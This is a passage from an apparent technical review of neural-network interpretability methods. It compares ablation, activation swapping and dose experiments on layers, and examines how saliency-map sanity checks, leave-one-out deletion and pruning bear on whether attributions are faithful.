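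E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ.

Here own_r is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ_r is the rate at which that contribution changes with the core's signal. If γ_r is negative, the direction contributes more as the signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. They call a direction with a positive γ_r a relay, since it passes the core's signal on.

A neuron in layer 31 of Mistral has own = −0.393 and γ = −0.398. The table compares its fitted line with a hypothetical backup that stays inactive until the core's signal is gone.

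| Dose | Mistral neuron, fitted line | Invented backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −0.79 | 0 |
| ½ | −0.59 | 0 |
| 0 (no verdict signal) | −0.39 | 0 |
| −½ | −0.19 | 0.4 |
| −1 (reversed) | 0.01 | 0.8 |

Both rise by 0.8 between the intact and reversed states. The Mistral neuron begins to change immediately, and the only change is that it no longer counts against the correct verdict.

Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The test concerned only the slope, so it doesn't show that the 68 responses were straight lines. Doses left out of the fit give better evidence about shape. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65–91% of the variance in results at ½ and −½, depending on the model. A quadratic curve through the same three doses predicted those results better, with about a sixth of the lines' weighted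 squared error. So the responses bend slightly but are smooth, which counts against a sudden switch in these directions. Beyond −1, the responses flatten out.

Two other findings suggest that the opposition is part of the trained network. First, the same directions responded in the models before instruction tuning. Second, directions whose input weights more closely matched what the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82. This match was computed without running the model. It predicted the directions' ordinary contributions about equally well, so it is not evidence about compensation specifically.

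The word "counterweight" also covers components that don't oppose the core. One direction in an attention head in layer 22 of Mistral has own = 0.302 and γ = −0.083. It supported the right verdict by about 0.22 in the intact model and by about 0.39 when the core's signal was reversed. It looks more like an active contributor with some spare capacity. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten later heads in the circuit for the Mary-and-John task followed the law, all as counterweights. Earlier researchers had labelled five of those seven as backups. A backup would be expected to have a negative slope, so the slope doesn't show whether those five were already opposing the name movers in the intact model.

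Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three directions they checked. This doesn't contradict the 30% figure, because swapping a neuron's value doesn't necessarily shrink the stream, whereas deleting a head usually does. They say that their check doesn't apply to deletion.

Their account shows another problem with ordinary ablation. Any replacement value v amounts to a dose of 2(m − v)/Δ. Suppose a core neuron is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m is 3. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −3 on the true statement, which pushes the model further towards "false" than the false partner would. On the false statement the dose is +3, which strengthens the correct signal. Zeroing the neuron therefore pushes both runs towards "false", even though the experimenter may think it only removed the neuron's information.

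The largest limitation is that the evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task, read at a single token, and from single directions that Ahmad and colleagues selected because their output weights favour or suppress words about truth. A whole layer writes thousands of numbers at once, and their effects may not be additive. In models with two core neurons, changing both slightly moved some later directions by more than the sum of the separate changes. The paper also does not rule out that some parts are inactive in the intact model and switch on only after damage. If such parts are common among whole layers, straight lines for selected neurons are weak evidence about layer removal.

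### Swapping a value and deleting it

Two other studies from 2026 show that replacing a layer's output with its output on another input measures something different from deleting it. Suppose a layer adds 5 to the logit on one input and 4 on another, and the rest of the model doesn't respond to the change. Swapping in the second output lowers the logit by 1, and deleting the output lowers it by 5. If the layer adds 5 on one input and −5 on the other, the swap lowers the logit by 10 and deletion still lowers it by 5. The swap measures the difference between the layer's contributions on two inputs, and deletion measures its full contribution on one, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

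*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* compares the two in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using five pairs of names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. For each pair, a search found up to six attention heads and feed-forward parts that moved the model's preference towards one sentence's answer when their activations were copied from that sentence into the other. The study then zeroed the same parts. The results below give each effect as a fraction of the intact difference.

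| Names | Preference recovered by swapping | Gap between swapping and zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 1.000 | 0.678 |
| Alice and Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 |
| Anna and Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Lucy and Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 |

In the most striking case, Anna and Mike, copying six parts carried the whole preference across, but zeroing those parts left 76% of the difference between the two sentences in place. Other parts could evidently supply much of the answer, although the experiment doesn't show whether they were doing so before the six were zeroed. The small gap for Lucy and Sam is weak evidence of agreement, because the search for that pair had missed about a third of the effect. As the arithmetic above shows, some gap would also appear in a model with no compensation, so we can't treat the range from 0.224 to 0.852 as a measure of self-repair.

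Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, worked with larger units, closer to the layers at issue here. They divided GPT-2 small into its 12 attention parts and 12 feed-forward parts and intervened on each at the last token of a prompt. One intervention set the part's output to zero. The other inserted its output from a different prompt on which the model had a similar lead and similar layer scores. They scored each intervention by

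sensitivity = average of (intact lead − altered lead)² / (2 × variance of the intact lead),

where the lead is the correct answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. Their method, Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, subtracts the sensitivity to zeroing from the sensitivity to swapping. A positive difference means that wrong content does more damage than no content.

On factual prompts, the first feed-forward part ranked first of the 24 by this difference, but ninth by zero ablation, eleventh by direct logit attribution and thirteenth by a gradient method. Swapping its output affected the lead 2.31 times as much as zeroing it. For example, the model correctly completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo", but that answer fell from first place to 95th when Guo and colleagues replaced this part's output with its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in".

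They then chose other prompts that shared the original's subject or kind of fact, to find out what information the part was passing on. The sensitivity was 0.214 when the prompts shared neither. It fell to 0.172 when they had the same subject and to 0.081 when they had the same kind of fact. So the part mainly passed later layers information about the kind of answer the prompt called for. Holding the late layers at their intact outputs removed 82% of the swap's effect, which confirms that most of the effect travelled through those layers.

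In their work on optimal ablation, Li and Janson treat the extra damage from a swapped value as contamination, while Guo and colleagues treat it as evidence that later layers use the content. Both can be right. A driver with a map may manage well without a road sign, but a false sign sends the driver the wrong way. The wrong turn shows that the driver reads the sign, but it overstates the harm of removing it. Similarly, swapping a value is a better test of whether the intact model used the layer's content than of whether the model can do without the layer. A small loss from deletion is poor evidence that the intact model did not use that content.

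The first feed-forward part did not have this role everywhere. On sentences about two names, the sign of its difference reversed, so removing it did more damage than giving it wrong content. Squaring the changes also hides whether a swap helped or hurt the correct answer. But the ranking was useful on the factual prompts. Guo and colleagues kept only the two top-ranked parts, the first feed-forward part and the attention part of layer 9, and zeroed the other 22. The model still answered 70.0% of prompts correctly. When they instead kept the two parts that zero ablation ranked highest, it answered 57.4% correctly, so ranking by single deletions had missed a part that the model could use when almost everything else was gone.

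### Standing opposition or a triggered backup

Whether compensation exists before the damage makes a large difference to each view. Suppose a first layer adds 10 to the logit, and a second layer makes up 7 of the 10 points lost when we remove the first. Such a network could be a partial version of either the erasure network or the self-repair network.

| | Second layer always opposes the first | Second layer is a dormant backup |
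|---|---|---|
| First layer adds, intact | 10 | 10 |
| Second layer adds, intact | −7 | 0 |
| Intact total | 3 | 10 |
| Loss without the first layer | 3 | 3 |
| Loss without the second layer | −7 | 0 |
| Loss without both | 3 | 10 |
| Interaction | 7 | 7 |

Removing the first layer causes a loss of 3 in both networks, and the interaction is also the same. With standing opposition, the neighbouring layer was already cancelling the rest of the first layer's effect, so the loss of 3 fairly measures what the first layer achieved in the intact model. This favours the matching view. Removing both layers adds little to the loss, because there was no backup to take over.

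Both critics of single removals are correct if the second layer is a dormant backup. The loss of 3 points then badly understates what the first layer did, while the direct score is right. Only removing both layers shows that together they account for all 10 points.

Evidence on whole layers leans towards standing opposition but does not settle the matter. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that, in intact models, the feed-forward part of each layer shrinks a typical direction in the stream by 10–47%. If nothing offset this general damping, even 10% per layer would leave only 35% of a signal after ten layers.

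*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skips layers in models that make predictions from tables. Later layers partly repaired the loss of a middle or late layer, but not the loss of an early one. The large drops in performance from skipping early layers are therefore less likely to understate what those layers supplied, at least in this kind of model. These results show where repair occurs, but each skip is again a single observation, so it can't show whether the repair began only after the layer was skipped or was already happening in the intact model.

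Patrawala and colleagues came closer to a decisive test. They multiplied one layer's output by a factor from −1 to 1 and added the result to the input of the next layer only. A factor of −1 removes the first layer's output from that input. In the intact model, the next layer tends to cancel part of this output. When the output was removed from its input, the next layer instead produced output in the same direction, most strongly in the early layers.

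A fixed linear rule can produce this result, which looks like a backup switching on. Suppose the next layer always adds a constant 2 in the predecessor's direction and subtracts 0.5 times whatever the predecessor wrote. If the predecessor wrote 10, the next layer adds 2 − 5 = −3. If we hide the 10, the same rule gives 2, so the layer's contribution changes sign.

### The whole-layer experiment that would decide

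What would separate the two accounts is a dose experiment on entire layers:

1. Take pairs of prompts with different answers, and move one layer's whole output from its intact value towards its value on the partner prompt in small steps. Small steps matter because, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove, interactions between components grow with the distance between the original and replacement values.
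2. Hold the final normalisation at its intact scale throughout, so that rescaling can't pass for repair.
3. At each step, record what every later layer contributes to the answer. Freezing one later layer at a time at its intact output, as Gong and colleagues do with attention heads, shows how much of the repair runs through that layer.
4. Repeat with random changes of the same size to the layer's output, to find out which responses are general reactions to disturbance.
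5. Continue to full removal, using the best constant as well as zero.

The first small step in removing a layer is the most informative. Suppose the layer adds 10 points and the first step removes 1 of them. If later layers immediately restore 0.7 points, and restore another 0.7 for each further point removed, they were already opposing the layer before the removal began. If they restore nothing until half the signal is gone and then recover 7 points by the end, compensation began partway through the removal.

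The answer could easily differ between layers, and one layer could show both patterns on different tasks. When the response starts only partway through the removal, the effect of a 10% reduction is a fairer standard for judging an attribution than the effect of full removal, because at 10% the later layers still behave almost as they do in the intact model.

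## Does passing a layer check support an explanation of the input?

Most explanations that people see mark words or pixels, so a dose experiment would not test them even if it settled exactly how much each layer contributed to an answer. The three views also differ on how much passing a layer check supports these explanations. If removal losses are the right standard for an attribution, a method whose shares match them gives some reason to trust its map of the input. If shares and losses measure different effects, or if removing one layer at a time gives misleading results, a match supports the map much less.

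### Same layers, different words

Suppose a classifier reads the review "Weak plot, superb acting". Its first layer adds 6 to the logit for "positive" because of the word "superb", its second layer adds 2 because of "acting", and neither layer affects the other. The table shows how two maps divide the credit.

| Word | Map A, layer 1 | Map A, layer 2 | Map B, layer 1 | Map B, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
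| plot | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| superb | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| acting | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Layer total | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Removing the layers causes losses of 6 and 2, so both maps pass the layer check perfectly. But map B wrongly attributes the answer mostly to "plot". Deleting that word leaves the logit unchanged, while deleting "superb" lowers it by 6.

The layer check tests each layer's total attribution, but the user sees each word's total. With 20 words and 32 layers, a perfect match with the removal losses fixes only 32 sums over 640 cells. Some layer attributions, such as Vessio's mixing weights, don't divide credit among words. A failed check is more informative than a passed one, because if a method passes credit back through the layers and gives layer 1 far too little, words that matter only through layer 1 will probably get too little as well.

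A map can also score positions inside the network correctly and still be wrong about the image. Grad-CAM, a popular method for image classifiers, scores positions in the last convolutional layer and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Rao, Böhle and Schiele point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that this explains only the part of the network after that layer, which is easier than explaining the whole network. When they compared methods at the same layer, the apparent differences between some of them nearly disappeared. Each position in a late layer can draw on a large area of the image, so a correct score for the position does not show which pixels mattered.

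### Randomising the weights

An older test also goes layer by layer, but it measures changes in the map instead of the output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the top layer's weights in trained image classifiers with random numbers and recomputed the map for the same image. They then did the same for each layer below, keeping the earlier replacements, until no learned weights were left. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others intact. A map that hardly changes can't depend on what the network learned.

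An explanation method may behave like an edge detector, which marks the outlines of objects without using a model. The result can still look like a sensible explanation. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, failed the test because its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks, the outline of a photographed bird was still visible in the maps, and the absolute scores kept much of their ranking. With the signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the gradient is. *Investigating Sanity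 Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) reports that integrated gradients passes or fails on images depending on whether the map includes that multiplication.

Removing a layer tests whether the model depends on it, whereas randomising the layer's weights tests whether the attribution map depends on them. Randomisation does not compare the size of the change in the map with the size of the layer's effect, so it can reject a map but can't confirm one. For example, a method that assigned credit to random pixels would pass.

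### What the critics found

One criticism is that the result depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a random network may highlight it too. When they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, guided backpropagation gave maps clearly different from those of a random network. In another task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with a label that depended on only one. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted only the espresso in the trained network, but both photographs in the random one. Yona and Greenfeld show this mainly through example maps, but these are enough to undermine the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model.

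Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* that the randomisation test also ranks explanation methods differently from input deletion. They replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation were better than the gradient methods at finding regions that mattered to the classifier, but scored worse on the randomisation test.

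Part of the explanation is noise. Adebayo and colleagues used several measures of similarity between maps, including the structural similarity index. For maps A and B it is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where μ is a mean, σ² a variance, σ_AB the covariance and C₁ and C₂ small constants. Two unrelated noisy maps have a covariance of about zero, which makes the second factor tiny. A noisy method therefore gets an excellent score even if its noise has nothing to do with the model. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy in this way.

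Randomising the upper layers also does not destroy everything below them. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the network respond to it, and a good map should leave the lake unmarked both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues consider a unit with random weights where one group of inputs is at least five times as strong as another group of the same size. They prove that the weak group has at most about a 6% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the strong one.

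Residual connections make the problem worse. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the end of a 34-layer residual network, the class logits stayed strongly correlated with their original values because most of the signal bypassed that convolution. The relevance map also barely changed, which was correct given how little the output had changed. Measuring the change in the output alongside the change in the map would catch such cases. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be used only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation affects a map, and never to rank the methods that pass.

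Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to reduce the noise. This narrowed the largest gap in similarity between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another. The other repair randomises the whole network and calculates

score = (entropy of the new map − entropy of the original) / entropy of the original.

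The entropy of a map that was noise from the start can rise only a little, so such a map no longer gets the best score. None of the ten methods tested was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset. But the entropy is calculated from a histogram of the map's values, which leaves out their positions, so moving all the scores to the wrong pixels would not change the result.

Researchers still run the original test as a routine check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between maps before and after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Low similarity shows only that the map depends on the weights, which is not enough to support that conclusion.

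### Deleting words one at a time

The most direct test of a word's importance is to leave it out:

leave-one-out score = f(full text) − f(text without the word).

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the removal loss from earlier to the input. It scores each word by hiding it from the attention layers and recording the change in the predicted class's logit. It then compares these scores with relevance propagation in BERT-base, the older 12-layer model, on short sentences from film reviews (SST) and on full reviews (IMDB).

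They used two versions of relevance propagation: AttnLRP, which passes some of the relevance back through the softmax, and CP-LRP, which bypasses the softmax by holding the attention weights fixed, as RelP does. Switching selected layers from AttnLRP to CP-LRP showed where the error arose. The table gives the average correlation with the leave-one-out scores.

| Layers that bypass the softmax | SST | IMDB |
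|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Layer 10 only | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| First six | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Last six | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Last two | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| All twelve (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On the short sentences, most of the error came from the middle and later layers, and bypassing the softmax more than doubled the agreement. Bypassing it hardly helped on the full reviews, and changing only the last two layers made the agreement worse. You et al. suggest that this is because words in longer texts overlap more in what they convey. It is therefore fair to say that the softmax causes the error on the short sentences, but not on the full reviews.

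The layer 10 result is a real example of the problem with maps A and B. Relevance travels from the output downwards, so changing the rule inside layer 10 can't alter the credit that layer 10's attention part or any later layer receives. It changes where that credit goes next, including which words get it. Checking those layers' shares would therefore give the same result for the maps made before and after the change, even though one agrees noticeably better with deletion.

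You et al. also show that relevance totals can be correct while the input scores are arbitrary. For example, a network that computes y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4 outputs 24. If relevance is split equally at every multiplication, multiplying the first two inputs first gives scores of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. Relevance adds up to 24 at every step in both cases, so checking totals cannot distinguish between them. Setting any input to zero also lowers the output by 24 in both cases.

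Leave-one-out is not an ideal standard either. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", deleting either may change nothing, just as with redundant layers. You et al. therefore also deleted many words in sequence, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. A good ranking produces a large gap between the model's outputs for the two orders. On SST the gap was 0.83 for AttnLRP, 0.79 for CP-LRP and 0.78 for the leave-one-out scores. On IMDB, where they deleted words in chunks, the gaps were 6.36, 6.75 and 3.14 respectively. So the rule that agreed much better with single deletions on SST did slightly worse when many words were deleted together, and on long reviews single deletions were a poor guide to joint ones.

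### The right output through the wrong channels

A map can also do well on joint input tests without explaining the original prediction. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) demonstrates this with a method that only maximises a standard score. The score comes from the insertion test, which starts from a blank image, adds pixels in the map's ranked order, and averages the predicted class's probability along the way. The method searches for the masks that raise the class's logit most at several stages of this process. On ImageNet photographs, it scored 0.729 with the VGG16 network and 0.849 with ResNet50, while the best of eleven established methods scored 0.487 and 0.566.

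The method's maps were scattered fragments. It was also suspicious that the method could start from a completely black image, which contains no evidence for any category, and make ResNet50 predict 97.1% of the categories that Zhang and McMillan asked for.

They suspected that the partial images reached the right answer by a different route inside the network, which they call pathway rerouting. To test this, they worked with channels, the separate feature detectors in a convolutional layer. They ran the full image and zeroed channels in the last feature block one by one, always choosing the one that lowered the class's probability most, until it had fallen to half or less. They then repeated the insertion test with this set S zeroed throughout:

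ρ = insertion score without S / insertion score with all channels.

If a map scores 0.8 normally and 0.64 without S, ρ is 0.8. A high ρ means the score depends little on the channels that supported the original prediction. S is the same for every method on a given image.

The table includes RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output. The filtered optimiser, Zhang and McMillan's remedy, blocks any step that would move an internal activation further from its value on the full image.

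| Method | VGG16: insertion | VGG16: ρ | ResNet50: insertion | ResNet50: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| Filtered optimiser | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.382 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.357 | 0.154 | 0.335 |

Zeroing the same number of random channels in VGG16 gave ratios of about 0.995 for every method, so the number of missing channels does not explain the drops. S is chosen so that removing it at least halves the probability on the full image. The optimiser's partial images lost only about a fifth of their score when S was removed, which is good evidence that other channels supplied much of that score.

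Some of that gap may have a simpler cause. The optimiser pushes the logit as high as it can, and a probability close to 1 can stay close to 1 even when the logit falls by several units. Calculating ρ from logits would show how much of the gap remains.

A low ρ does not show that a map explains the input either. Integrated gradients has a low ρ, but its insertion score is so small that there is little to explain. Another filtered version of the optimiser had a ρ of 0.424 on VGG16 and still produced 95.2% of the requested categories from a black image. The test was also weaker on a vision transformer, where Zhang and McMillan masked image patches instead of channels. The values of ρ were close, at 0.453 for the optimiser and 0.467 for AttnLRP, which was not built to exploit the score.

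### Explanations after pruning

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that a layer can affect how a model uses its input even if the model performs equally well without it. The researchers removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models (Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and two sizes of Qwen-3), starting with the layers that changed the direction of the stream least, and tested each model on eight datasets.

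At every stage they made new explanations with LIME and Kernel SHAP. Both methods alter the input many times and fit a simple model to the resulting outputs, so they give scores for words but none for layers. Tropeano and colleagues judged the explanations by two measures, each averaged over the top 10% to 50% of words:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the top words

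sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence with only the top words.

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. These are the results for LIME on Llama-3 8B with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.1% | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 82.0% | 0.088 | 0.349 |
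| 4 | 82.2% | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 82.3% | 0.336 | 0.116 |
| 12 | 80.0% | 0.333 | 0.123 |
| 16 | 80.7% | 0.373 | 0.110 |

Removing one layer barely changed accuracy but made the explanations far worse on both measures. Removing three more layers restored the explanations. This could be due to an interaction between the layers or to LIME being unstable on this task, and the study doesn't establish which.

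Scores declined more steadily in other cases. When Llama-2 lost eight attention layers, its accuracy on the same questions fell only from 77.7% to 76.5%, while comprehensiveness fell from 0.282 to 0.112. Tropeano and colleagues found that pruning made explanations less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and method, but in only 8 of 16 for Llama-3.

Both measures depend on the model's confidence, which complicates the comparison. If deleting the top words lowers confidence from 0.9 to 0.5, comprehensiveness is 0.4. A less confident model that goes from 0.6 to 0.5 scores 0.1, even if the explanation found the right words. Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge that falling confidence may account for part of the decline. But it can't account for the single-layer result in the table, where sufficiency rose, because lower confidence tends to reduce both measures.

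The explanations' agreement with the words human annotators had marked stayed fairly stable as layers were removed, so a user reading the explanations would be unlikely to notice the change. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanations remained plausible while becoming less faithful.

The study explained each pruned model separately, so it doesn't test whether an explanation of the original model was correct. It does show that a near-zero loss of accuracy after removing a layer is weak evidence about the layer's role in handling the input. Measuring the drop in logits on each example might have revealed more.

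### Testing layers and inputs together

Deleting inputs shows whether the marked words control the output. A layer test can also show whether they do so through the computation the model used on the full text. For a language model, researchers could adapt Zhang and McMillan's design by adding words back in the map's order while ablating the layers with the largest shares, then comparing the damage with what the same ablation does on the full text. They would need to keep intact the early layers that every input depends on, because removing those would make any map look well grounded.

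Whether passing a layer check predicts a correct map must be tested separately, on inputs for which part of the correct map is known. Rao and colleagues built such inputs for images. They put four photographs in a grid, processed each separately and gave each its own classifier, so that no photograph could affect another's result. Any credit given to one photograph for another's result is therefore a mistake. Two of the four photographs showed the same class, which exposes methods that mark familiar objects whether or not the classifier used them.

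The equivalent test for a language model would use two similar passages and a question, with every route from the second passage to the answer blocked. For each method that scores both words and layers, researchers would record two numbers on every example: the rank correlation between its layer shares and the removal losses, and the fraction of its credit that falls on the first passage. The construction doesn't determine the right scores within the first passage, so researchers could delete groups of words there. The comparison should include maps whose scores are shuffled across words but whose layer totals are preserved. These maps will pass the layer check and fail on the input, so they show how misleading the check can be.

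To support an explanation of the input, a layer check would have to predict how accurate the attribution map is, both on new examples and on a model that wasn't used to choose the methods. It would also have to predict this better than input deletion, which is easier to run and tests the words directly. If, among examples with equal deletion scores, those with better layer agreement have more accurate maps, a layer check is worth running before showing someone a highlighted text. Otherwise, it is still useful for finding faults inside the network, but it gives readers no extra reason to trust the map.
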